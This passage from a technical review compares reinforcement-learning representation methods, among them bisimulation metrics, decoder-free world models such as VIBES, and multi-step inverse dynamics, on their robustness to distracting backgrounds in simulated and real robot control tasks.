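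They also trained DBC to drive a simulated car on a busy highway, using five cameras on its roof. After 100,000 training steps, the car covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, although DeepMDP's crashes were less violent. DeepMDP, which Gelada and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the encoder to predict the reward and its own representation of the next state, but has no loss that compares pairs of states.

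The Control Suite comparison didn't include plain SAC. In the driving test, SAC covered more distance than every other method except DBC. The early results therefore didn't show how much of DBC's robustness on the Control Suite came from its metric.

### How the guarantee gets lost

The exact metric assigns distance 0 to two images that differ only in the ball, but the policy-dependent metric does so only if the policy already ignores the ball. For example, a half-trained policy might reach the target in ten steps when a motionless ball lies on the left, but never reach it when the ball lies on the right. The rewards then differ from the tenth step on, so the distance between the two situations is 0.99¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 90. Training on that distance teaches the encoder to keep the ball's position, which helps the policy keep reacting to it.

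Even an optimal policy can cause this problem. Luo and colleagues describe two actions that are equally good in the long run but earn different immediate rewards. If the policy chooses between them based on the background, the distance between two images that differ only in background is above zero.

The policy-dependent metric can also merge states that should stay separate. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) construct two states in which the policy chooses different actions but earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in both. The metric merges them because their average rewards are equal. The researchers propose averaging the reward difference over pairs of actions instead, which gives a difference of ½. But under a random policy, this also gives a state a positive distance from itself, and therefore from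 a copy of itself with a different ball. Their Control Suite tests used clean images, so the results don't show how the change affects robustness.

Learning from stored experience adds further errors because the rewards and actions in the replay buffer come from older policies. Two stored steps may show the same arm position but record different torques, and DBC's target distance is then positive even though the states are identical. P̂ is also inaccurate, and the critic's error changes the same encoder. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) develops a general theory of when distances and similar structures carry over safely to a simplified system, but a network trained on samples matches any such structure only approximately.

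Sparse rewards can make these distances collapse. If every stored reward is 0, the target is 0.99 times the predicted next distance, so the only stable solution is to put all states at distance 0. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) identifies ways such representations can degenerate and presents a modified method that handles sparse rewards better.

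### Seven methods on six backgrounds

Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP across 370 combinations of task and noise. Besides DBC, they tested:

- DBC-normed, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's version, which caps the length of the representation;
- MICo, which compares randomly paired next states instead of searching for the cheapest pairing;
- SimSR, which measures the angle between representations of length 1;
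- RAP, which corrects the reward difference for the randomness of the policy.

The comparison left out DBC-normed's exploration bonus and inverse-dynamics loss to focus on the metric. DBC-normed's scores may therefore understate the full method's performance.

The main image experiments cover 14 Control Suite tasks with six backgrounds: the original, a still image in grey or colour, a video in grey or colour, and Gaussian noise. Each method had five runs of about 2 million steps for each combination of task and background, with the same kind of background in training and testing. The results below are the reported returns averaged over the 14 tasks.

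| Method | Clean | Grey video | Colour video | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

Grey video, the usual test in earlier work on these metrics, lowers SAC's score by only 21 points. Gaussian noise lowers it by 178 and is the hardest of the six backgrounds overall. DBC scores lowest in every condition, including clean images. Grey video harms DBC and DBC-normed more than the other methods. On the task of spinning a hinged body, which Zhang and colleagues had used to show DBC's robustness, DBC averages 838 on clean images and 0 with grey video.

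Different settings may explain part of that reversal. Zhang and colleagues list a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for DBC, while Luo and colleagues, who relied mainly on published code, used 10⁻³. But SAC and DeepMDP also used 10⁻³, and neither failed in the same way.

Some individual tasks also had large changes that the averages don't show, including increases. SAC's score for moving a small ball to a target rose from 327 on clean images to 884 with grey video. The clean result has a 95% confidence interval of more than 500 points either way, so the rise may only mean that a few clean runs never began to learn.

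### Easy Reacher

| Method | Clean | Grey video | Colour video | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 606 | 314 | 262 | 275 |
| DeepMDP | 136 | 187 | 166 | 169 |
| DBC | 126 | 154 | 180 | 179 |
| RAP | 930 | 972 | 960 | 962 |

Grey video halves SAC's score on this task, and Gaussian noise lowers it about as much. DBC-normed, MICo and SimSR score below 240 on every background. Like DeepMDP and DBC, they fail even on clean images, so their low scores with video backgrounds don't measure the effect of distractors.

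RAP is barely affected by any background, but probably not because of metric learning. RAP's distance combines the lengths of two representations with the angle between them. Its published settings give the angle a weight of 10⁻⁶, which, as Luo and colleagues point out, almost disables metric learning. RAP also uses half the learning rate of the other methods, a representation of 100 numbers instead of 50, and an extra network that predicts rewards. Its reward-prediction and self-prediction losses have a weight of 10⁻⁴, compared with 1 in DeepMDP.

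That last difference may matter on Reacher, where reward comes only inside the target. DeepMDP, which adds those two losses to SAC at full weight, scores 470 points lower than SAC on clean images. Perhaps the losses outweigh the critic's weak early signal. The study doesn't test RAP's settings one at a time, so the reason for its success on Reacher is still unclear.

### Noise behind the robot

The Gaussian noise in these experiments covers only the background, whereas a poor camera would add noise to the whole image. In Reacher, the background makes up 96.5% of the pixels, which leaves about 250 clean pixels of arm and target in an 84 by 84 image. This might even make the arm easier to find, because the arm is the only smooth region in the image.

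Luo and colleagues were surprised that the noise was harder than video and call for further study. The video clips may have been too easy. They all come from a collection labelled "driving car" and change little from frame to frame. They also supply only about 1,000 frames to each of ten parallel simulators, so a network is trained on the same frames many times in 2 million steps, whereas the noise never repeats. An earlier study of Atari games found natural video harder than Gaussian noise, so which is harder may depend on the task.

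Noise seems to hurt performance most when the relevant object is small. In the task with the small ball, only 0.3% of the image, about 20 pixels, is relevant. SAC scored 888 on this task with colour videos and 6 with Gaussian noise.

Experiments without images help to separate ignoring noise from finding the arm. When SAC received Reacher's true state along with 32 random numbers of standard deviation 8, it still scored 897. Ignoring separate noisy inputs is evidently not the main difficulty on this task. In a harder version, Luo and colleagues multiplied the state s and the noise ξ together by a random matrix A, so that the learner received

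x = A · (s, ξ).

Applying the inverse of A would recover the state exactly, so no information is lost. Yet on six tasks, every method's score dropped sharply as the noise grew, though DeepMDP and SimSR held up best. An image is more like this version than the easier one because no single input value gives a joint angle.

### Self-prediction and layer normalisation

SimSR did best when the input was the true state plus noise. To find out why, Luo and colleagues looked at layer normalisation, which rescales a representation z before the actor and critic use it:

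z ↦ α · (z − mean(z)) / std(z) + β,

where the mean and standard deviation run over the entries of the vector, and training sets the scale α and shift β for each entry. All the image encoders in the study already had this layer, but most of the encoders for state input did not. The next table averages returns over six tasks with 32 noise numbers of standard deviation 8, and 12 runs per task.

| Method | Predicts | Metric loss | Without layer normalisation | With it |
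|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | nothing extra | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | reward and next representation | no | 364 | 790 |
| MICo | nothing extra | yes | 411 | 516 |
| DBC | reward and next representation | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | reward and next representation | yes | 520 | 570 |
| SimSR | next representation | yes | 776 | 772 |

Adding prediction alone lowers SAC's score by 71 points, adding normalisation alone raises it by 111, and adding both raises it by 355. With both, DeepMDP matches SimSR without using a distance metric. SimSR gains nothing from the added normalisation layer, presumably because it already scales its representations to length 1. When Luo and colleagues removed the self-prediction loss from a basic version of SimSR, its performance dropped badly.

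Self-prediction and normalisation may work so well together because an encoder can reduce its self-prediction error just by making all its outputs smaller, and normalisation prevents this. On images, removing the normalisation layer substantially lowered the scores of all the methods, so SAC's respectable results with video backgrounds already include the layer's benefit.

DBC makes the same two predictions as DeepMDP and adds the metric loss. With normalisation, it scores 312 to DeepMDP's 790, which suggests that the metric loss hurts performance here. DBC is also slower than DeepMDP. On images, its updates take 2.03 times as long as SAC's, compared with 1.44 times for DeepMDP.

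### Measuring what the encoder ignores

A return doesn't show whether the encoder has discarded the noise, because a policy can succeed with a cluttered representation or fail with a clean one. Luo and colleagues therefore measure the encoder directly. They take an image that the policy encounters and compute two average distances in the representation. Pos is the distance to images with the same robot state and different noise, and Neg is the distance to other images chosen at random. The denoising factor is

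(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

If random images are 1.0 apart on average and images with the same robot state are 0.25 apart (Pos), the factor is (1.0 − 0.25) / (1.0 + 0.25) = 0.6. An encoder that ignores the noise completely has Pos = 0 and a factor of 1. A factor of 0 means changing only the noise moves the representation as far as switching to a random image.

A high factor shows that the encoder has removed the noise, but not that it has kept enough information for the task. For example, an encoder that kept only one of Reacher's joint angles would also score 1, although no policy could reach the target using that angle alone.

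Different policies also visit different states, which affects the factor. To compare the metrics fairly, Luo and colleagues had one SAC agent with layer normalisation collect all the data, and trained a separate encoder alongside it using only the loss under test. The agent never used this encoder.

On the six state-input tasks, the metric losses removed some of the noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Layer normalisation improved the self-predicting encoder substantially and the metric encoders only modestly. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not help further. MICo's factor stayed low, as its definition would suggest, because MICo can give two equivalent states a positive distance.

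SimSR's results also suggest that good performance doesn't depend on accurate distances. It was the best method on state input, even though it can't reproduce the metric it nominally learns. Its distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it can't exceed 2, while the true distances on Reacher go up to 100.

Adding reward prediction to self-prediction raised the denoising factor only slightly. *Understanding Metric Learning*, a poster by Luo, Ni and colleagues on the same study, also lists reward prediction as mattering little. By contrast, Tomar and colleagues had found that representations collapsed when they removed reward prediction. The two studies used different tasks and inputs, and may also have differed in how they guarded against collapse. In Luo and colleagues' version, the encoder predicts the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, which makes it harder for the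 two to shrink together.

### Backgrounds that appear only in testing

Luo and colleagues tested the image policies on backgrounds from held-out clips in another 56 combinations. After training with a single still image, every method struggled when the image changed, as expected when the background never varied in training. After training with grey videos, even SAC, which uses no metric, lost little on unseen ones, so good results on unseen grey videos are weak evidence for a metric. Colour videos caused a larger drop. The training and test clips all show driving scenes, so the test doesn't cover completely different kinds of background.

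### Grouping states instead of matching distances

A metric may be more useful for grouping states than as an exact target. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, presents CBM, a method that keeps 128 learned reference points, called prototypes, in the representation space. CBM estimates each image's distance to every prototype from the difference in reward and in predicted next representation, then trains the encoder to assign the image to the prototypes nearest by this distance. The assignment depends mainly on which prototypes are closest, so an error that stretches all the distances does less harm than in DBC.

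Liu and colleagues added CBM to DrQ and DrQ-v2 and trained them on the Distracting Control Suite with all three distractions at the easy level. With CBM, both learned faster and scored higher on all six tasks, including easy Reacher. On the pole and walking tasks, they also trained DrQ-v2 with only CBM's model of how the representation changes. The model helped by itself, and adding the clustering helped further. This is better evidence for bisimulation than DBC's results because it separates the effect of the clustering from that of the model, but it covers only two tasks and one level of distraction.

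Freed and colleagues consider learned metrics brittle and sensitive to their settings, so they drop distances and train a world model towards the original yes-or-no relation.

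## World models with and without image reconstruction

A world model learns to predict how the representation changes after each action. Training a policy on these predicted steps reduces the amount of experience needed on the robot. Dreamer, the best-known family of world models, learns its representation partly by reconstructing camera images from it, as the autoencoders on the PyBullet arm did. Most later attempts to make world models robust either confine the background to a separate part of the representation or stop reconstructing the image.

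### An arm on a speckled background

Lötzsch's bachelor's thesis, *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2017), is an early warning about reconstruction. Lötzsch trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a star-shaped target using 64-by-64-pixel images, some with white dots scattered over the background. Before any reinforcement learning, Lötzsch trained encoders with access to the true state. An "internal model" predicted the joint angles and target coordinates from the image, while an autoencoder predicted the same numbers and also reconstructed the image.

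In the best of six runs, the dots lowered the autoencoder's success rate from 90% to 62%, while the internal model's rate rose from 63% to 73%. Lötzsch attributes this to convolutional layers being able to filter out dots in an input more easily than a network can draw them. (The thesis once calls the internal model an inverse model, but the model predicts the arm's state, not its actions.)

That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Averaged over all six runs, the autoencoder had a higher success rate with the dots (31%) than on the plain background (16%), because five of its six policies almost never reached the target on the plain background. Even with the true state as input, DDPG, the algorithm that trained these policies, had success rates from 0% to 100% over 15 runs. The dots were also identical in every image, so they were neither input noise nor a distractor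 in the sense used here. Subtracting the average image removed most of them and brought the autoencoder's best run back to 89%.

Another result in the thesis casts more doubt on reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on images reconstructed the arm almost perfectly, yet the best of six policies using its encoding reached the target in only 25% of episodes. DDPG's unreliability may explain part of the low success rate, but accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee an encoding that a policy can use.

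### Dreamer's objective

Dreamer has a memory. Its latent state sₜ summarises what the model has seen up to step t, and four networks work with it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MInCo*, describe them as follows:

- the representation model p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) computes the state using the current image;
- the transition model q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) predicts the state without that image;
- the observation model q(oₜ | sₜ) redraws the image from the state;
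- the reward model q(rₜ | sₜ) predicts the reward.

Training maximises the sum over time of

ln q(oₜ | sₜ) + ln q(rₜ | sₜ) − β · KL( p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Here it measures how far the new image shifts the state from its prediction. To train the policy, Dreamer freezes the world model and trains an actor and a critic on short sequences of states generated by the transition model.

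The problem with distractors starts with the image term, ln q(oₜ | sₜ). If the observation model models pixel errors as Gaussian with fixed variance, this term is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error summed over all pixels, so an error in a pixel of the street scene counts as much as an equal error in a pixel of the arm.

In an 84 by 84 image of Reacher, only about 250 of the 7,056 pixels show the arm and target. Suppose the image is greyscale and a video plays in the background. If the model's reconstruction leaves out the arm and target, and each of those pixels is off by 100 as a result, the squared error rises by 250 × 100² = 2.5 million. If it draws the arm and target perfectly but replaces the video with its average, which is typically off by 30 per pixel, the error rises by 6,800 × 30² ≈ 6.1 million. A latent state with limited capacity can therefore reduce the error more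 by encoding the video than by encoding the arm.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues identify a further problem, which they call an information conflict. The image term favors a state that contains as much information about the image as possible, while the KL term penalizes information that the previous state and action didn't already imply. The two terms conflict little when the background is still, because the state can carry the background forward. A moving video brings new pixels in every frame, so storing them raises the KL term and omitting them raises the image error.

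Any variational autoencoder makes a similar trade between detail and compression, but the trade becomes a defect when most of the information being kept or discarded is background.

### Giving the background its own model

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2021, still reconstructs the image, but it uses two models, a task model and a distractor model. A learned mask combines their images pixel by pixel into one reconstruction. Training encourages the task model to predict the reward and discourages the distractor model from carrying any information about it. The policy receives only the task model's state.

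TIA's mask can handle a video playing behind an arm, but not a shaky camera. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* that camera movement also shifts the arm's pixels. TIA also assumes that the task and the distractors evolve independently, which fails if a distractor such as a ball can hit the arm.

Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, keeps only information that actions can affect and that matters for the reward. Sun, Zang and colleagues object that this tends to overlook things that affect the reward but are outside the robot's control, such as the target in Reacher.

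Both methods still have to reconstruct the whole image during training. *RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) tested them with moving video backgrounds. The methods sometimes separated the robot from the video and did well, but their results varied widely between runs, and some runs failed.

### Removing the decoder

Removing Dreamer's image reconstruction term doesn't work well, because only reward prediction then keeps the state from collapsing to a constant, and it does so weakly when rewards are rare.

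RePo deals with this by setting a budget. It maximises the information that the latent states give about rewards while capping the information they take from images. In practice, it maximises the expected sum of ln q(rₜ | zₜ), where z is the latent state, subject to

Σₜ KL( p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) ‖ q(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ) < ε.

Training raises the weight of the KL term when the term exceeds its budget, the cap ε, and lowers the weight when the term is below it. RePo also splits the KL term into two parts, one that moves the prediction towards the state and one that moves the state towards the prediction. Zhu and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on both the budget and the balance between these parts.

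On six Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds, RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than Dreamer, TIA and Denoised MDPs. Zhu and colleagues also compared RePo with Dreamer on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a furnished room with two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none.

RePo, however, penalizes information that is hard to predict, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Random television clips are hard to predict, but a steadily rolling ball is not, so encoding the ball adds little to the penalty.

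RePo's encoder also performs worse on backgrounds absent from its training data. To address this, Zhu and colleagues retrain only the image encoder in the new scene and leave the world model and policy unchanged. They require the new encodings to stay within the range of the old ones, but not to occur with the same frequencies, because a robot whose encoder works poorly visits different situations from one whose encoder works well. The method also needs paired recordings of the same movements in both scenes. With ten such pairs, policies trained against still backgrounds nearly recovered their performance against video backgrounds within 50,000 steps on three tasks.

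HRSSM, by Sun, Zang and colleagues, adds two training signals to a version of Dreamer without the decoder. It masks half of every image sequence in blocks of 10 by 10 pixels by four frames, and trains the state computed from the masked sequence to match the state computed from the full one. It also trains the distances between states to approximate a bisimulation metric. On the easy Reacher task with grey driving videos as distractors, HRSSM scored 881, and 905 when the test videos came from a new category.

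Masking seems to contribute more to HRSSM's performance than the bisimulation loss. With only the bisimulation loss, HRSSM failed to learn an acceptable policy on Reacher, while masking alone did about as well as the full method on nearly half the tasks. But random masks can hide small, important objects, and Sun, Zang and colleagues suspect that this is why the full method did worse than the bisimulation loss alone on the pole task. HRSSM also did poorly at catching a ball in a cup, where rewards are sparse and provide little information for learning the bisimulation distances.

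MInCo replaces the image term with a comparison between two randomly shifted copies of the same image sequence. A small network is trained to predict one copy's encoding from the other's. Unlike many contrastive methods, MInCo doesn't push encodings of different images apart. Sun, Zhang and colleagues chose this because a half-trained cheetah robot may be stuck in one pose for several frames, and those frames should have similar representations.

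MInCo reports better results than earlier visual world models on tasks with moving backgrounds. Comparing the two copies can't be what removes the background, because both contain the same background video and an encoder could match them by that video alone. More of the filtering probably comes from the dynamics term, whose weight MInCo increases during training, and from an added loss for predicting actions.

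### The four parts of VIBES

VIBES, the world model that Freed and colleagues published in November 2026, also has no decoder. It trains four networks together.

The *encoder* passes each image through convolutional layers and a recurrent network, so its output also depends on earlier images and actions. It computes a mean vector of 50 numbers, rescales it to length 1, and adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 to each number to produce the latent s.

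The *latent dynamics model* predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action. The *reward model* predicts the reward from the latent and the action. The *adversary* also predicts the next latent, but has access to all the earlier images and actions. It exists only for training, and the policy never uses it.

The objective adds up, over all time steps,

log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log p_adv(sₜ | history) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ),

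where "history" stands for all earlier images, actions and latents. The first two terms compare the dynamics model with the adversary. Suppose the latent contains the arm's joint angles but not its velocities. The adversary can work out the velocities from earlier images and predict the next angles well, while the dynamics model has to guess. The gap between them lowers the objective, and training can close it by adding the velocities to the latent. (In the actual system, the dynamics model also has a recurrent memory of past latents, from which it could work out the velocities.)

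The derivation of VIBES starts from the same kind of bound as Dreamer's. Dreamer assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the current image, so anything useful for drawing the background has to be in the state. Freed and colleagues instead let each image depend directly on earlier images. The unknown probability of the image then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the bound and cancels, so VIBES needs no decoder.

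Training alternates between the adversary, which learns to predict latents as well as it can, and the other networks, which treat the adversary as fixed. Freed and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient if the adversary is at its optimum. In practice the adversary only comes close, so they cap the comparison at 0 to prevent a slow adversary from making the dynamics model appear better than a perfect model.

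### What the proofs cover

Under an optimal adversary, the objective equals

C − Δ − M.

C is a constant. M measures how badly the dynamics and reward models fit the latents they receive. Δ measures how much information the history adds about the next latent and the reward beyond what the current latent contains. If the models are flexible enough to make M zero, maximising the objective means finding the encoder with the smallest Δ.

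Freed and colleagues also prove that every best solution groups histories into a bisimulation relation if some encoder and model can reach Δ = 0 and M = 0 and the training data cover all histories and actions.

The encoder in VIBES can't meet this condition. Its Gaussian noise gives every latent some probability under every history, so no history can be identified with certainty from its latent. Freed and colleagues prove that such an encoder can satisfy the reward condition exactly only if the reward doesn't depend on the history. With noise as small as 0.01, the overlap between well-separated latents is negligible, so the encoder may come close. The bisimulation result still describes an ideal case rather than the system they tested.

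Neither proof implies that VIBES will discard a distractor. An encoder that kept every detail of the past would also have Δ = 0, and grouping each history only with itself is a valid bisimulation relation.

The bottleneck formed by the fixed vector length and fixed noise must be what leads the encoder to discard the background. All the mean vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, so if the encoder spreads them apart according to the background, it leaves less distance between the vectors for different arm positions. The noise then blurs those positions more, and predictions of the reward and the next latent get worse.

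A standard formula for noisy channels gives a rough idea of how tight this bottleneck is. A vector of 50 numbers with total signal power 1 and noise variance 0.01² per number can carry at most

50 · ½ · log₂(1 + (1/50) / 0.01²) ≈ 191 bits

per step. An uncompressed colour image of 84 by 84 pixels takes about 169,000 bits, so the latent can't come near to storing the picture. But Reacher's six state variables at 10 bits each need only 60 bits, and the position and velocity of a rolling ball would need another 40. If the background videos had 400 frames in total, the number of the current frame would fit into 9 bits. The bottleneck therefore favours dropping irrelevant detail without strictly forcing it, at least for distractors with a short description. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't formalise this pressure.

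### Moving distractors

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on the easy level of the Distracting Control Suite, with moving cameras, changing colours and background videos together. They trained with four videos and tested with four others. The table shows selected mean returns after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals. DreamerV3-12M is a recent version of Dreamer with roughly 10 million learned parameters.

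| Method | Six-task mean | Easy Reacher | Ball in cup | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 930 ± 12 | 844 ± 95 | 574 ± 56 |
| VIBES without adversary | 606 ± 27 | 925 ± 21 | 593 ± 158 | 556 ± 23 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 ± 49 | 360 ± 280 | 144 ± 96 | 639 ± 101 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | 598 ± 63 | 591 ± 247 | 611 ± 82 |
| CoRe | 586 ± 38 | 340 ± 118 | 798 ± 59 | 744 ± 78 |
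| DreamerV3-12M | 277 ± 10 | 332 ± 17 | 103 ± 36 | 547 ± 7 |

The cleanest test of the objective is the version of VIBES that keeps the architecture but restores a Dreamer-style image reconstruction term. On Reacher, replacing that term with the new objective raises the score from 360 to 930. The adversary contributes almost nothing to this gain, since VIBES scores 925 without one.

The adversary helps more on other tasks, especially catching the ball. Without it, the objective favours latents that are easy to predict. This does no harm if the arm's motion is deterministic and the camera shows it clearly, and Freed and colleagues argue that the adversary's term is then a constant. If a distractor obscures the robot, some of what the encoder learns from the next image is unpredictable. The version without an adversary penalises the encoder for recording this information. In full VIBES, the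 penalty largely cancels because the adversary can't predict the information either.

Reconstruction did little or no harm to running (469 with it, 489 without it) and none to walking. Freed and colleagues leave the reason open, but the results are consistent with reconstruction doing more harm when the video fills more of the image. The video fills less of it in these two tasks because the robots' bodies are larger than Reacher's thin arm or a small ball, and the suite keeps the floor opaque.

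VIBES does much better than the other methods on Reacher. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods emphasise what the robot's actions influence and so neglect the target, while VIBES has to preserve it to predict the reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 and HRSSM also predict the reward. In DreamerV3, the image term probably outweighs the reward term. HRSSM has no image term, but its random masks may hide the target or the tip of the arm. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

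VIBES's lead over HRSSM also depends heavily on Reacher, which accounts for more than half of the 102-point difference in the six-task mean and is the only task with a statistically significant difference.

The comparison scores for CoRe and for SAC and QT-Opt with cropping come from older papers. Freed and colleagues' appendix specifies the test videos only for their own configuration, so the copied scores may come from different videos. The leads over those methods are therefore less certain than the leads over DreamerV3 and HRSSM, which Freed and colleagues ran themselves. The cut-off at 500,000 steps also favours fast learners, and CoRe's score on Reacher at the medium level was still rising steeply at that point.

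The latents suggest that VIBES ignores the background. Freed and colleagues rendered each of ten Reacher movements in front of ten videos, and the latents followed the movement and barely changed with the video. The nearest neighbours of individual latents came from images with different backgrounds but the same arm pose relative to the target. In some of these images, the arm and target were rotated together around the base. The same torques earn the same rewards in the original and rotated positions, so a bisimulation relation can merge them even though the joint angles differ.

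### A case where Dreamer keeps up

Realistic ManiSkill places a simulated robot arm in front of photographs of real rooms. Each episode uses one of 88 scenes and keeps it fixed until the end. The arm has to lift a cube or turn a tap. Freed and colleagues report these returns after about 100,000 training updates:

| Method | Learned parameters (millions) | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
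| DreamerV3-12M | 10.5 | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| VIBES without adversary | 1.4 | 509 ± 81 | 365 ± 261 |
| DreamerV3-1M | 0.7 | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 |
| TIA | 13.8 | 274 ± 196 | 47 ± 26 |
| Denoised MDPs | 7.5 | 155 ± 80 | 71 ± 31 |
| RePo | 1.7 | 83 ± 18 | 92 ± 70 |

DreamerV3-12M has the highest average on both tasks. Its lead over VIBES isn't statistically significant (p = 0.25 for the cube and 0.11 for the tap), but six runs per method are too few to show that the two are equal. DreamerV3 also collected about 203,000 steps of experience for the same number of updates, twice as many as VIBES, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

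The scores for HRSSM, TIA, Denoised MDPs and RePo come from Sun, Zang and colleagues, whose DreamerV3 baseline reached only 138 on Turn Faucet. They used an unofficial version of the DreamerV3 code and built HRSSM on it. Their result shows that masking and the bisimulation loss improved that version, but it is poor evidence that Dreamer can't handle realistic rooms. Their low scores for RePo are also hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' report that it mastered both tasks. Implementation and training length can evidently matter as much as the choice of objective.

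DreamerV3 performs at least as well as VIBES here, even though its representation is organised largely by background. Freed and colleagues took latents from 50 episodes and found the five nearest neighbours of each in other episodes. For DreamerV3-12M, about 41% of the neighbours came from the same scene on each task. For VIBES, the shares were 8.0% on the cube task and 5.6% on the tap task, still above the 1.1% expected by chance.

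The fixed scenes probably make this possible. Once DreamerV3 has stored the room at the start of an episode, it can predict the room at every later step, so the image term and the KL term hardly conflict. However, it needs enough capacity to reconstruct both the robot and 88 rooms. The small DreamerV3-1M falls to 105 on Turn Faucet, which fits this explanation, although shrinking a network also weakens everything else it does. VIBES needs less capacity. It has 3.3 million parameters, and 1.9 million of them belong to an adversary that is not used after training.

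Training and testing also use the same 88 scenes, so a policy can rely on having seen a room before without scoring lower. The test therefore doesn't measure how well DreamerV3-12M would do in an unfamiliar room.

### When the reward changes

An arm trained to reach a red disc may later have to reach a blue one. If the blue disc never affected the reward, VIBES may have dropped it from the latent, and no new policy trained on that latent could find it. The encoder and world model would then need retraining. RePo has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues suggest training it to predict several rewards at once, but this helps only if the future tasks are known in advance.

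A model trained by reconstruction is more likely to represent the blue disc already, because the disc is in the picture. But a model with too little capacity can lose a small disc as easily as a thin arm. DreamerV4, a newer model in the family, avoids this shortage by using much larger models and datasets, and it learns from unlabelled video before it is given a particular task. For a robot that will do one job in a cluttered place, VIBES's smaller model is the better choice. Freed and colleagues don't test how much of that model would still be useful if the job changed.

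## Keeping only what the arm's actions can change

Training a representation without reward, to keep what the robot's actions can change, can avoid tying it to a single task. Methods that do this use inverse dynamics, where a network predicts the robot's action from the representations before and after a step. If the arm's elbow has bent further, the torque on that joint was probably positive. The street scene behind the arm would have changed in the same way under any torque, so encoding it doesn't improve the prediction.

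### Why the background cancels

In an exogenous block MDP, this follows from Bayes' rule. Let π(a | s) be the policy that collected the data, and suppose that it ignored the irrelevant part ξ. Given everything visible before and after the step, the probability that it took action a is

p(a | s, ξ, s′, ξ′) = [π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)] / Σ_b [π(b | s) · p(s′ | s, b) · p(ξ′ | ξ)],

where the sum runs over all possible actions b. The factor p(ξ′ | ξ) is the same for every action, so it cancels, and the best prediction depends only on the arm.

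The background is therefore useless for predicting the action, but an encoder that copied the whole image would predict the action just as well. Removing the background requires an additional constraint during training, such as a limit on how much information the representation can hold.

### Positions that a single step doesn't separate

One-step prediction can also discard too much. Suppose an arm moves between the nine cells of a 3 by 3 grid, and walls separate the three cells of the middle row, so the arm can enter or leave them only from above or below. If an encoder gives all three cells the same code, M, it loses the arm's column there, but its prediction error doesn't increase. A move from the top row to M must have been "down", and so must a move from M to the bottom row, whichever column the arm was in.

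AC-State, the method of *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* by Lamb, Islam and colleagues, looks further ahead. It compares the current image with one k steps later and predicts the *first* action the robot took on the way, by reducing

−log p(aₜ | φ(oₜ), φ(oₜ₊ₖ), k),

with k drawn at random up to some maximum. Suppose the arm starts in the top centre cell and is in the left cell of the middle row two steps later. Its first action must have been "left". If it ends up in the right cell of the middle row, the first action must have been "right". An encoder that uses M for both cells can't predict which, so training pushes it to separate them. Among the encoders with the lowest error, AC-State looks for the one with the fewest distinct codes, which is what removes the background.

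Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real six-jointed arm that moved between nine positions, some separated by walls. Six hours of random actions produced 14,000 samples. The distractions around the arm were a television playing a video at double speed, flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp, four drinking-bird toys and passing people. Afterwards, they tested how well a separate classifier could predict the arm's position from each encoder's output. The last column shows how far the moves implied by the learned codes differ from the real ones.

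| Encoder | Position accuracy | Error in the learned moves |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Prediction of the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| One-step inverse dynamics | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step encoder ignored the television but tended to merge the three middle positions, as the theory predicts. The merge can't have been complete, because losing the column in the middle row would have capped accuracy at 7/9, or 78%, if the arm spent equal time in each position.

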